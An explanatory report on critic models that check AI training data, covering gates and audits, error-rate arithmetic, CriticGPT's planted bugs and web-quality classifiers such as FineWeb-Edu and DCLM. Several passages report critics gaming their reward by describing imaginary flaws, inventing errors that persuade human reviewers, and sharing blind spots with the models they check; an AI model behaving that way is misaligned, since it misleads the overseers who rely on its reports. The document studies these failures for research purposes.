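# Critic models that check training data, and the errors they share with the data's source

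## What a critic of training data does

Training data is the text, images or recorded actions from which an AI model learns. Developers assemble it with automated systems, and much of it now comes from other AI models, so errors get in at a scale that people could not check by hand. Many developers therefore use another model, called a critic, to find the bad items. The critic checks one item at a time and gives each a score or a verdict such as keep or reject.

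A critic uses little enough compute that it can check an entire dataset, but it makes mistakes. Its approval of an item is informative only if it would probably have rejected a bad one. If the critic fails on the same items as the system that produced them, its report looks the same as it would for a clean dataset.

### Where the data comes from

A language model learns first from a large body of general text, most of it web pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage in unusual detail for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Simple rules about web addresses, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then scored these documents with a quality classifier, a small model that takes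 little compute to run. They had trained it to prefer text resembling a few collections of instructions, explanations and chat transcripts over ordinary web text, so "quality" here means resemblance to those collections. They used the scores to set how often each document appeared in training. In one of the team's examples, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents are left out and the top 5% appear seven times.

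Models write much of the rest of the training data. Olmo 3's next training stage used 100 billion tokens (word fragments), and the team classes more than half of them as synthetic: mathematics, code, worked reasoning, and question-and-answer pairs drawn from Reddit and Wikipedia. The data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens while preparing a 20-trillion-token training mix for Arcee's model Trinity Large, mostly by having models rephrase good web pages (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Synthetic text often goes through the same filters as other text. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes one suite of classifiers for both.

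Later stages of training also need labels, which are judgements such as which of two answers is better or whether a solution is correct. People supply some of these labels, but they have more trouble as models improve and make subtler mistakes. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives this problem as the reason for building a critic called CriticGPT. Other labels come from models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote training answers for the Japanese model family LLM-jp-4, then graded them on a five-point scale for accuracy and four other qualities.

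Nobody can read all this data. At one minute per document, one person would need about 80,000 working years to read the 9.7 billion web pages in Olmo 3's pool. Specialist datasets are smaller, but expert review is expensive, which limits how much gets checked. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) built a medical training corpus of 534,000 examples, and one clinician checked 60 items from an earlier version.

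In this report, the *pipeline* is the system that collects, selects, labels or generates the data being checked. The *critic* is a separately trained or prompted model that judges the pipeline's output item by item. A *gold label* is the verdict accepted as correct for an item, and it should come from experts, from running the code to see whether it works, or from a reliable record.

The term "gold label" is used loosely. In MeditronFO, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 322,000 multiple-choice questions and their answer keys, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues call those keys gold labels too. When the same model later gives an answer that matches the key, the match shows that the model is consistent, not that it is right. Human verdicts can also vary. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit in which models from two families checked programming tasks and humans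 then checked a sample. Two of the researchers, blind to the models' verdicts, reviewed 15 code changes that had passed their tests but that the audit had marked as wrong. One researcher judged 10 of them incorrect, and the other judged 12 incorrect.

### Gates and audits

Developers use critics as gates and for audits, and write-ups often fail to distinguish the two. A gate decides which items enter the training set. An audit estimates how many bad items a set contains, and how many remain after gating. A gate has to judge every item, but it is still useful if some of its verdicts are wrong. An audit can use a random sample, but the verdicts on that sample have to be right, which in practice requires gold labels.

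The same distinction applies in manufacturing. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, gives the wartime testing of bullets as the original case. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, so inspectors tested a random few and accepted or rejected the whole lot. NIST stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its quality. A gate on training data can test every item, since reading an item does not destroy it, but it still does not measure the quality of the items it accepts.

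*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a typical filter. A model called GLM-5.2 judged synthetic records of AI agents at work, found at least one error in 1,542 of them and passed the other 2,871 for training. The researchers then had a second model, GPT-6 Sol, assess 100 records from the unfiltered set, and the two models agreed on 91%. The researchers reasonably present this as a measure of how much the outcome depends on the choice of judge. It can't be used to count the bad records among the 2,871, because both models may accept the same bad record.

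Adding gates does not supply the missing count. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes three gates between generation and training for a model from the company Writer: rule-based filters, a model that checks whether the task succeeded, and a panel of two judge models. Each gate yields a count of what it removed. A gate's mistakes carry over into any model trained on its output. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines a judge model that screened machine-written database queries and whose verdicts also shaped the corpus for further training of in-house models. Nobody had planned to study that judge's reliability, and the audit began when analysts complained.

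MeditronFO uses both a gate and an audit. For the gate, gpt-oss-120b answered each multiple-choice question up to eight times, and the team dropped the question if no answer matched the key. This removed 41,984 rows. For the audit, a clinician rejected 10 of 60 items, or 16.7%. The team changed the pipeline in response, so that figure no longer describes the final corpus. The only audit of the final corpus came from two judge models, which flagged 12.2% and 9.7% of a sample. The true error rate could be higher or lower than these flag rates, because the judges miss some bad items and flag some good ones. On the clinician's 60 items, they caught 9 and 8 of the 10 rejects but also flagged 17 and 11 of the 50 accepted items. Each judge identified only 3 of 6 factual errors and 1 of 4 hallucinations.

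An audit also goes out of date once someone acts on it. For the benchmark in *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026), human reviewers measured the defect rate among items that had passed the automatic checks, then removed the defects they had found. The measured rate applies only to the pool before the removal. The researchers point out that estimating the rate in the released set would require a fresh sample.

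### Four counts

Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 question-and-answer items, of which 1,000 are wrong. A critic checks them all and flags 60% of the wrong items and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones.

| | Critic flags | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Good items | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,050 | 8,950 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of bad items that the critic flags, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The *miss rate* is the share of bad items that it accepts, 400 of 1,000, or 40%, and equals one minus recall. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good items that it flags, 450 of 9,000, or 5%. The *residual error rate* is the share of bad items among those it accepts, 400 of 8,950, or about 4.5%. If the developer deletes everything the critic flagged, the error rate falls from 10% to about 4.5%, but the dataset also loses 450 good items.

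The residual error rate depends on the pipeline as well as the critic. Write $b$ for the share of bad items at the start, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-alarm rate:

$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

The same critic leaves a residual rate of about 0.9% when 2% of items are bad at the start, and about 15% when 30% are bad.

The number of flags is a poor guide to any of this. In the example, the critic flags 10.5% of the items and the true error rate is 10%, but the two are close only because the false alarms, over 40% of the flags, happen to offset the misses. At a true rate of 2%, this critic would flag 6.1%. When the target is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) checked 975 web documents that a safety classifier had rated as severely harmful, and confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign,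 including source code and safety data sheets. The researchers accepted this because a flag only added a model-written reflection to the document. Deleting the flagged documents instead would have discarded a lot of harmless text.

Papers use different names for these rates, so it helps to check the denominator. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports a "miss rate" of 3.2% for a system that checks medical answers. This is the share of accepted claims that were wrong, which this report calls the residual error rate. *VisionFoundry* (2026) reports a "false accept rate", also 3.2%, for a critic of synthetic images. This is the share of wrong candidates that the critic accepted (one of 31), which this report calls the miss rate.

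*RARE* (2026), on a benchmark for search systems, gives all four counts for two filtering steps, with human judgements as gold labels. The filters wrongly passed 20 items, which the researchers describe as 4.2% of the 480 they checked. Since the filters had accepted only 240 of those, the residual error rate is 8.3%. Recall was 89.6% for one step and 83.6% for the other, but half the sampled items were flagged and half were accepted, and sampling this way can greatly overstate a critic's recall. If 120 flagged and 120 accepted items were drawn from the 10,000 in the example, about 69 of the flagged items and 5 of the accepted ones would be bad. Recall in that sample would be about 93%, while the true figure is 60%.

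### What the critic cannot find on a second pass

Suppose the developer deletes the 1,050 flagged items and runs the critic again on the remaining 8,950. If it gives each item the same verdict as before, it will report no errors, even though 400 bad items remain. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) calls the general problem a verification ceiling, meaning that what the verifier can judge limits how good the filtered data can get.

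A critic's results can vary from run to run, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In the medical system that Masimov and colleagues studied, a single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the confirmed errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. (Each run seems to have checked its own set of answers, which may explain some of the variation.) Those percentages count only errors that at least one run had flagged. To look for errors that every run had missed, an internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts, and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second model had disputed. After correcting for that, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274, with a 95% interval from 95 to 963. All five errors were of one type, a slightly wrong threshold,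 range or grade of recommendation, and two were the same wrong heart-rate threshold in different answers.

Accepted items can be clean. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), people checked 49 records that both a judge model and a rule-based grader had accepted, and all 49 were correct. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A random sample of 49 from the 8,950 accepted items in the example would also contain no errors about one time in ten.

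The four counts also don't show what the missed items have in common. Suppose two critics each have 60% recall. The first misses bad items more or less at random, so the 400 it misses are a mixture of wrong dates, faulty sums and misread questions. The second accepts all 400 items that present an outdated rule as current and catches every other bad item. Both critics produce the same four counts. The first reduces every kind of error by about 60%. The second removes none of the outdated-rule errors, which then make up all the remaining errors, up from 40%. A kind of error that a critic consistently accepts is called a blind spot. Whether another checker would help depends on error correlation, the extent to which the two make mistakes on the same items.

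Simple rules also miss errors. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, turned fifteen years of Taiwanese national examinations into a test for language models. To remove questions that depend on a missing figure, they used a filter that looked for phrases referring to one. It removed 6,113 questions, and they reported the problem as solved. They later withdrew another 2,180, of which 85.8% were figure questions that the filter had missed, such as one asking for the muscle marked with an asterisk. They had tested the filter for questions it wrongly deleted, because they could count those. The questions it missed were not marked, so finding them took a second review of all 148 subjects.

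Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, used voting to check synthetic programming tasks. Their pipeline ran several model-written solutions to each task on every test input and took the most common output as correct. People then checked 150 tasks that had passed the automatic verification and found wrong test outputs in 12.7% of them. In 94% of those cases, the cause was the same. The task asked for a function without specifying how to read input or print results, and its tests ended up with an empty expected output. Voting presumably can't catch this, because solutions that print nothing all agree. The team added a fixed rule that rejects the pattern.

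## Training a critic on human judgements and planted errors

Fixed rules, like the one X-Coder added, can only reject errors that someone has already noticed and described. To catch the rest, a developer needs a critic that has learned what a bad item looks like. The most direct way to build one is to have people judge some items and train a model to predict their verdicts.

### Ten thousand verdicts

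In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) trained a critic to filter statements of everyday knowledge. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate statements about causes and effects, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape", and had about 6.5 million after removing duplicates. Crowd workers accepted 78.5% of a sample. To filter the statements, the researchers collected human verdicts on 10,000 chosen at random, one verdict each. They trained the critic, a classifier far smaller than GPT-3, on 8,000 of these and kept 2,000 for tuning and testing. The critic scores every statement, and the researchers discard those that score below a threshold they choose.

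| Corpus | Statements | Share that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, lenient cutoff | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, strict cutoff | 2.5 million | 96.4% |
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the critic's error rates. The unfiltered corpus held about 1.4 million statements that raters would not have accepted. The lenient cutoff removed a little under 60% of those, along with about 11% of the good statements. The strict cutoff removed about 94% of the bad statements and more than half of the good ones. West and colleagues could afford to discard so many because GPT-3 produced statements for about a tenth of a cent each. A small model trained on the strictly filtered corpus wrote acceptable inferences 87.5% of the time, against 78.4% for the same model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

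The critic learned to judge whether the two halves of a statement fit together, as well as how smoothly it was phrased. Some of GPT-3's bad statements were only awkward, but others joined two sensible halves that contradicted each other, as when X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. A version of the critic that could not relate the two halves was worse at ranking good statements above bad ones. Its average precision was 87.1, compared with 94.0 for the full critic and 79.3 for random scores.

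All the accuracy figures measure agreement with crowd workers, and crowd workers doing the same task also supplied the critic's training labels. If many of them shared a misconception, the critic would learn it and the evaluation would not reveal it. This matters little when the question is how someone feels after an argument, since ordinary people are about the best authority on that, but it matters much more for computer code, where the person judging may not see the bug.

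### Planting the bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic meant to read code written by ChatGPT, quote the faulty passages and comment on each. The project's contractors, who also supplied ratings for ChatGPT's training, had a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing one answer, but still caught far fewer bugs than the models did.

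The team had contractors edit ChatGPT's answers to introduce subtle bugs. In the paper's example, the original code makes several separate empty lists. The contractor replaces it with a shorter expression that looks equivalent but creates several references to a single list, so changing one changes them all. Contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the edited code, and if it found the bug in all three attempts, they were supposed to plant a trickier one. The team did not enforce this strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

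Next, the same contractor compares four critiques of the edited code. Three are written by models, and one is made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it identified the planted bug, whether it missed anything else serious, whether it raised trivial issues and whether it described a problem that doesn't exist. They also give each critique an overall rating.

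The team used these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how contractors would rank critiques. They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the critic's parameters to favour critiques that the reward model scores highly. After training, a search procedure generates 28 critiques of each answer and picks one based on the reward model's score plus an adjustment for the number of passages highlighted. The paper's token counts imply a training set of roughly 7,300 answers with planted bugs and 5,700 unmodified ones.

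Planting errors gives cleaner labels because the contractor rating the critiques already knows one thing a good critique should say. With an ordinary answer, the contractor has to work out whether an obscure complaint is true and whether all the critiques missed something worse. Often there is no serious bug to find, so the comparison depends on style. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about any other question. They also agreed more about which critique was better overall when they had a description of a known bug.

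The team also trained critics using only comparisons on code without planted bugs. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that the noisier rankings produced a worse reward model. GPT-4, not human raters, scored the critics here, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

Other fields can use the same method. For *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote flawed solutions to hard science questions, and models inserted errors into worked solutions to mathematics problems. Recchia and colleagues built these sets to test critics, which raises its own problems (see "Measuring what the critic misses").

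### What people don't think to plant

McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs contractors planted were more severe and harder to spot than natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a rater had already caught in ordinary work. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's critiques only 63% of the time on natural bugs. Even the natural set leaves out every bug that the first rater missed, which are the ones an audit most needs to find.

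More worryingly, according to the paper's appendix, the critic learned during reinforcement learning to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The training data created this blind spot, and a test on more planted bugs from the same contractors would not show it. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT was sometimes less thorough on natural bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, though it was also trained with less computing power. It did better than a version of ChatGPT trained with similar computing power, on natural bugs as well as planted ones. So the planted bugs helped overall, but probably made the critic less attentive to some kinds of error. A developer using this method would do well to base the planted errors on real failures of the pipeline rather than on what contractors find easy to invent.

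### The audit of "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues then used CriticGPT to check ChatGPT's own training data. The critic wrote one critique of each answer in a large set that human raters had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise, second raters who saw no critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. McAleese and colleagues report finding hundreds of errors.

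The 24% and the 6% can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of the answers that the critic flagged and the second is a share of all the answers that second raters saw. So they don't show that the critic finds four times as many errors as a second person would. If the critic flagged a quarter of the "flawless" answers, the confirmed problems would be 24% of that quarter, or 6% of the whole set, the same rate as the second raters. If it flagged half, the rate would be 12%, and if it flagged a tenth, 2.4%. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many answers the critic flagged.

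The reviewers may also have been too ready to believe the critic, since they saw a specific criticism that the second raters did not. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem that the model has made up. Better evidence comes from a different task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The key test used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Where its verdict was wrong, people working alone were right 61.5% of the time, and people who saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse. Those who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did no worse than people working alone (64.0%). Where the fact-checker was right, seeing this evidence raised accuracy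 from 71.3% to 79.3%.

An audit could copy that design by showing reviewers the suspect passage and any evidence, but not the critic's conclusion. It could also mix in false critiques of sound answers and count how often reviewers accept them. Without a check like this, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 24% and 6% comes from real errors that people miss when working alone, and how much comes from persuasion. I expect some of both in most audits, since unaided raters miss a lot.

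Neither figure measures recall. Suppose the critic flags 2,000 of 10,000 answers and reviewers correctly confirm 480 as bad. If the other 8,000 contain 120 bad answers, the critic's recall is 80%. If they contain 1,120, its recall is 30%. In both cases, reviewers confirm 24% of the flagged answers. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the CriticGPT paper, describing what it reports as "a preference or a per-critique comparison". The complaint is right about the "flawless" audit but a little unfair to the whole paper, which also charts the share of planted bugs caught.

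The audit does provide good evidence for a more modest claim, that the critic's flags are a useful guide to where people should look. The team also found they could catch more problems, with fewer invented ones, by starting with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest. *ACT as Human* (2025) builds a labelling system around this idea. One model labels the data and another estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. People then review a sample weighted towards the likely errors, up to a fixed budget.

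Answers that CriticGPT did not flag may also contain errors that it shares with ChatGPT, because every version of both models in the study started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model. If that checkpoint had learned something false, ChatGPT could repeat it and CriticGPT could fail to flag it. The study did not test for this. OpenAI's later code reviewer is similar in that the same model writes the code and reviews it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that people changed their code in response to 46% of its comments on AI-written changes and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. They take this as a sign that oversight is holding up, but these figures cover only the comments the reviewer made. When they measured how many already confirmed issues the reviewer found, it consistently found a smaller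 share in AI-written code than in human-written code.

### Invented errors and nitpicks

A critic that makes more complaints will catch more real bugs and also report more false ones, a pattern McAleese and colleagues saw across their models throughout the project. They distinguish invented problems from nitpicks, which are true but too trivial to matter. In one of their examples, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so files in a folder whose name merely started the same way would pass. CriticGPT caught this, but it also made a nitpick, complaining that the function opened files only for reading, although no other mode had been requested.

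CriticGPT's search procedure lets the user adjust the trade-off between finding real bugs and reporting imaginary ones. A larger bonus for highlighted passages gives longer critiques, which contain more of both. The researchers tried four settings, which gave between two and five highlights on average, and said they did not know which would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect a dataset and train a model for each setting, which cost too much.

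The right setting depends on what a false alarm costs. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of showing a finding to a programmer, which amounts to

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where $p$ is the chance that the finding is correct, $S$ is the cost that catching a real bug saves, $V$ is the cost of having a person check the finding, and $F$ is the damage that a false alarm does. A programmer who gets too many false alarms will stop reading the comments, so OpenAI tuned its reviewer to give up some recall. For the automated checks it uses while training code-writing models, it does the opposite and accepts oversensitive ones. A filter on cheap synthetic data is closer to the second case, as West and colleagues' strict cutoff shows. A filter on data that experts spent hours writing is closer to the first.

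Rewarding a critic only for its verdicts can encourage it to make things up. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic of mathematical proofs at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Experts scored each proof as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The critic wrote an analysis and a score, and earned a reward of

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

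where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the critic's. It also had to follow a set format. Nothing in this reward depends on whether the problems in the analysis exist. Faced with a flawed proof, the critic could describe an imaginary gap, give the right score and collect the full reward.

To fix this, experts also rated the critic's analyses, and the team trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores were no less accurate. But the team had just trained the critic to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, so expert ratings from before and after that training would be stronger evidence that the analyses improved.

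A critic can reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and this is common enough to look for in any critic that explains its verdicts. The researchers behind *Critique to Verify* (2025) filtered a set of model-written critiques to keep only those with correct verdicts. When people checked samples of 30, they judged the content sound in 77% to 80% of them, so the reasoning was faulty in roughly one in five. A critic that reasons badly may do well on a test set and then fail when the pipeline starts making a different kind of mistake. This is why Recchia and colleagues test whether a model can name the actual error as well as whether it can tell that a solution is wrong.

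### People and critics together

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors write critiques with CriticGPT's draft in front of them. These critiques were more thorough than those from people alone, and had fewer invented problems and nitpicks than those from CriticGPT alone. But they were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, which fits how the contractors worked. They often deleted the critic's comments or left them unchanged, and seldom added new ones. Jain and colleagues cite the result as a case of a team failing to beat the AI, while McAleese and colleagues stress that the team offered a better balance of coverage and false claims than any setting of the critic did. Both readings are fair. In an audit, having people review a critic's flags will cut the false alarms but do little about the misses.

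In one experiment, the gold labels came from the official tests for programming contest problems, so they did not depend on anyone's opinion. The team gave contractors two solutions to a problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. This was a hard test, because the critic was an early version without the search procedure and the team had generated a great many solutions to find such difficult pairs. Still, the result suggests that critics may not help people on the items where they most need help.

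The project depends on the assumption that catching more bugs leads to better labels, and so to a better model. McAleese and colleagues did not test this, and they give a reason it might be false. Critics may remove some human biases but add new ones, and if the new biases are consistent, they could make the trained model worse. When raters make unrelated mistakes, training can average many of them out. If every rater takes advice from the same critic, they make similar mistakes, and a model can learn these as if they were part of the task.

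An experiment on a different kind of labelling shows how strongly a model's suggestions can influence people's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people assigned themes to quotes from community discussions, with five people to each quote. Without help, the majority's labels had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. The number of quotes given one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Agreement among the labellers also rose, which would normally be a sign of reliable labels. Using the assisted labels as the answer key raised GPT-4's own score from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1. The labellers were crowd workers doing a subjective task, so experts looking for definite errors would probably be harder to sway. But collecting at least some human labels before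 anyone sees the critic's is an easy remedy.

### Critics in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its labelling process. By late 2025, Trębacz and colleagues were describing CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment because OpenAI had built it for simpler tasks. Its successor can search a whole code repository and run the code, which helped it catch more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. They say the successor also exposed inconsistencies in evaluation datasets that OpenAI had trusted.

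Critics are now routinely used to make data, often without special training on human verdicts. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes using the model itself to help with quality control at each of the later stages of training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a verifier that checks each generated example against source references and in other ways, including running code and asking judge models, then accepts the example, discards it or sends it back for repair. A critic that reports errors that don't exist could do extra harm here, because the generator might "repair" a correct answer into a wrong one.

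Some companies use critics to check the work of human experts. Scale's *building autoraters for expert level reasoning data* describes a system in which two models solve a problem separately and debate any disagreement, and a third model decides whether the expert's answer is right. On the company's most advanced dataset, this system caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. It also flagged more correct answers as wrong, with the rate rising by an average of 29 percentage points across Scale's tests. Scale considers this worthwhile, but half the answers in its test sets were wrong, and real data usually contains far fewer errors. At those rates, in a set of 1,000 answers with 90 wrong, the system would catch about 53 more wrong answers than a single model and flag about 260 more correct ones.

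Scale also reports that the share of items flagged at its final human review fell from 9% to 1% once models had checked the items first. If the final reviewers kept catching errors at the same rate as before, errors fell by as much as those figures suggest. The true improvement was smaller if the errors the models missed were also the hardest for people to see.

There is less evidence that a critic's choices lead to a better model. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) used a critic to pick which recordings of real coding sessions to train on. The resulting model solved 47.8% of 500 programming tasks, compared with 46.2% after training on a random selection and 46.6% with no extra training. The critic's selection beat the random one by eight tasks, which could easily be luck.

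DeepSeek went furthest in replacing human labelling when training its proof critic. As the proofs got harder, Shao and colleagues had the critic write many analyses of each one, and had the meta-verifier check every problem reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no problems in any analysis, the proof got full marks. The team sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' in quality checks, and experts who graded the final system's answers to the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, gave it 118 points out of 120. But if the critic overlooks a proof's flaws in every analysis, the proof gets full marks and goes into the critic's next training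 set as an example of a correct one.

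## Critics trained on another model's scores

DeepSeek's critic wrote many analyses of each proof, and doing the same for billions of web pages would take far too much compute. To filter text on that scale, developers use a quality classifier, and they seldom pay people to label its training examples. Two other methods are common. In the first, a large language model scores a sample of pages and the classifier learns to imitate the scores. In the second, developers choose a collection of text they consider good, and the classifier learns to tell it apart from ordinary web text.

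With planted bugs, contractors knew where the error was, but a web page has no agreed right answer. Recall and the miss rate therefore can't be measured until someone decides what counts as a bad page. Developers usually skip that step and judge the classifier by how well a model trained on the pages it selects does on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

### Imitating a larger model

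In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used the first recipe to make FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages. They started from FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of English web text that they had cleaned with simple rules. They drew 460,000 pages at random from one snapshot of the web and had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score each page's educational value from 0 to 5.

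Under the prompt's rules, Llama adds up a page's score from five possible points, none of which is for being correct. The first is for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. The second is for touching on matters relevant to education, even superficially, and the third is for being coherent and introducing concepts from the school curriculum. The fourth is for resembling a textbook chapter, and the fifth is for being perfectly suited to primary or grade school. Penedo and colleagues aimed the prompt at school level so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers.

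The team then trained a much smaller model to predict Llama's scores. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear formula turns those numbers into a score. The team fitted the formula to 410,000 of Llama's scores and kept the other 50,000 for checking. They rounded the predicted scores to whole numbers and kept every page that scored at least 3, so a raw score just above 2.5 is enough. They chose this cutoff because it gave the best balance between results on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and results on other benchmarks. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of GPU time. The pages that passed contain 1.3 trillion tokens, a little under 9% of FineWeb.

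At this cutoff the small model had an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of the right pages that the model keeps with the share of the pages it keeps that are right. Here a page counts as right if Llama gave it at least 3, so the score measures how well the small model reproduces Llama's judgments. It could be just as high if those judgments were a poor guide to educational value.

### Telling a "good" set from the web

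Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used the second recipe to build a dataset called DCLM-Baseline. They gathered about 200,000 examples of the kind of text they wanted. Some came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and the rest were popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They then trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words, to distinguish these examples from about as many random web pages. A page's score is roughly the classifier's confidence that it is the kind of text they wanted. They ranked the whole pool by this score and kept the top 10%.

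No model rates pages in this recipe, but language models wrote many of the good examples, so their style still influences the critic.

Li and colleagues chose the good set and the cutoff by experiment. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on different selections and compared them on 22 tasks, using a scale on which 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Using the instructions and Reddit posts as the good set gave a score of 41.0. Wikipedia gave 35.7, and a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to gave 37.5. Keeping the top 15% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score to 39.8, and keeping the top 20% lowered it to 38.7. In a smaller experiment, fastText beat a method that asks a language model whether each page is helpful (30.2 against 28.6). The team also found that human judgements of quality were of limited value in picking training data.

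Neither FineWeb-Edu's cutoff nor DCLM's limits how many bad pages get through. FineWeb-Edu keeps every page that meets a fixed score, so the share it keeps depends on what is in the pool. DCLM keeps the top-scoring tenth of pages, even if all the pages in the pool are good or all are bad.

### Where the scores go up

Both recipes do well on benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues trained models of identical design on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. Using FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, while one trained on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a newer filter that reuses the FineWeb-Edu prompt,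 and the filtered data beat a random selection on eight benchmarks.

These comparisons are fair because only the data differed, and an 11-point rise on ARC is unlikely to be due to chance. But the advantage seems to depend on limited computing power for training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough computing power, unfiltered web text beat all five filtered versions they tried, including DCLM's (see "What filtering does to the model trained on the result").

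The gains are also uneven. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models, gives results for each benchmark after training on about 100 billion tokens from each dataset. UltraFineWeb is the MiniCPM team's own filtered version of FineWeb.

| Benchmark | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | UltraFineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier questions | 59.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| ARC, harder questions | 25.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
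| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 22.2 | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 55.6 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 39.0 | 38.1 | 39.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 73.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
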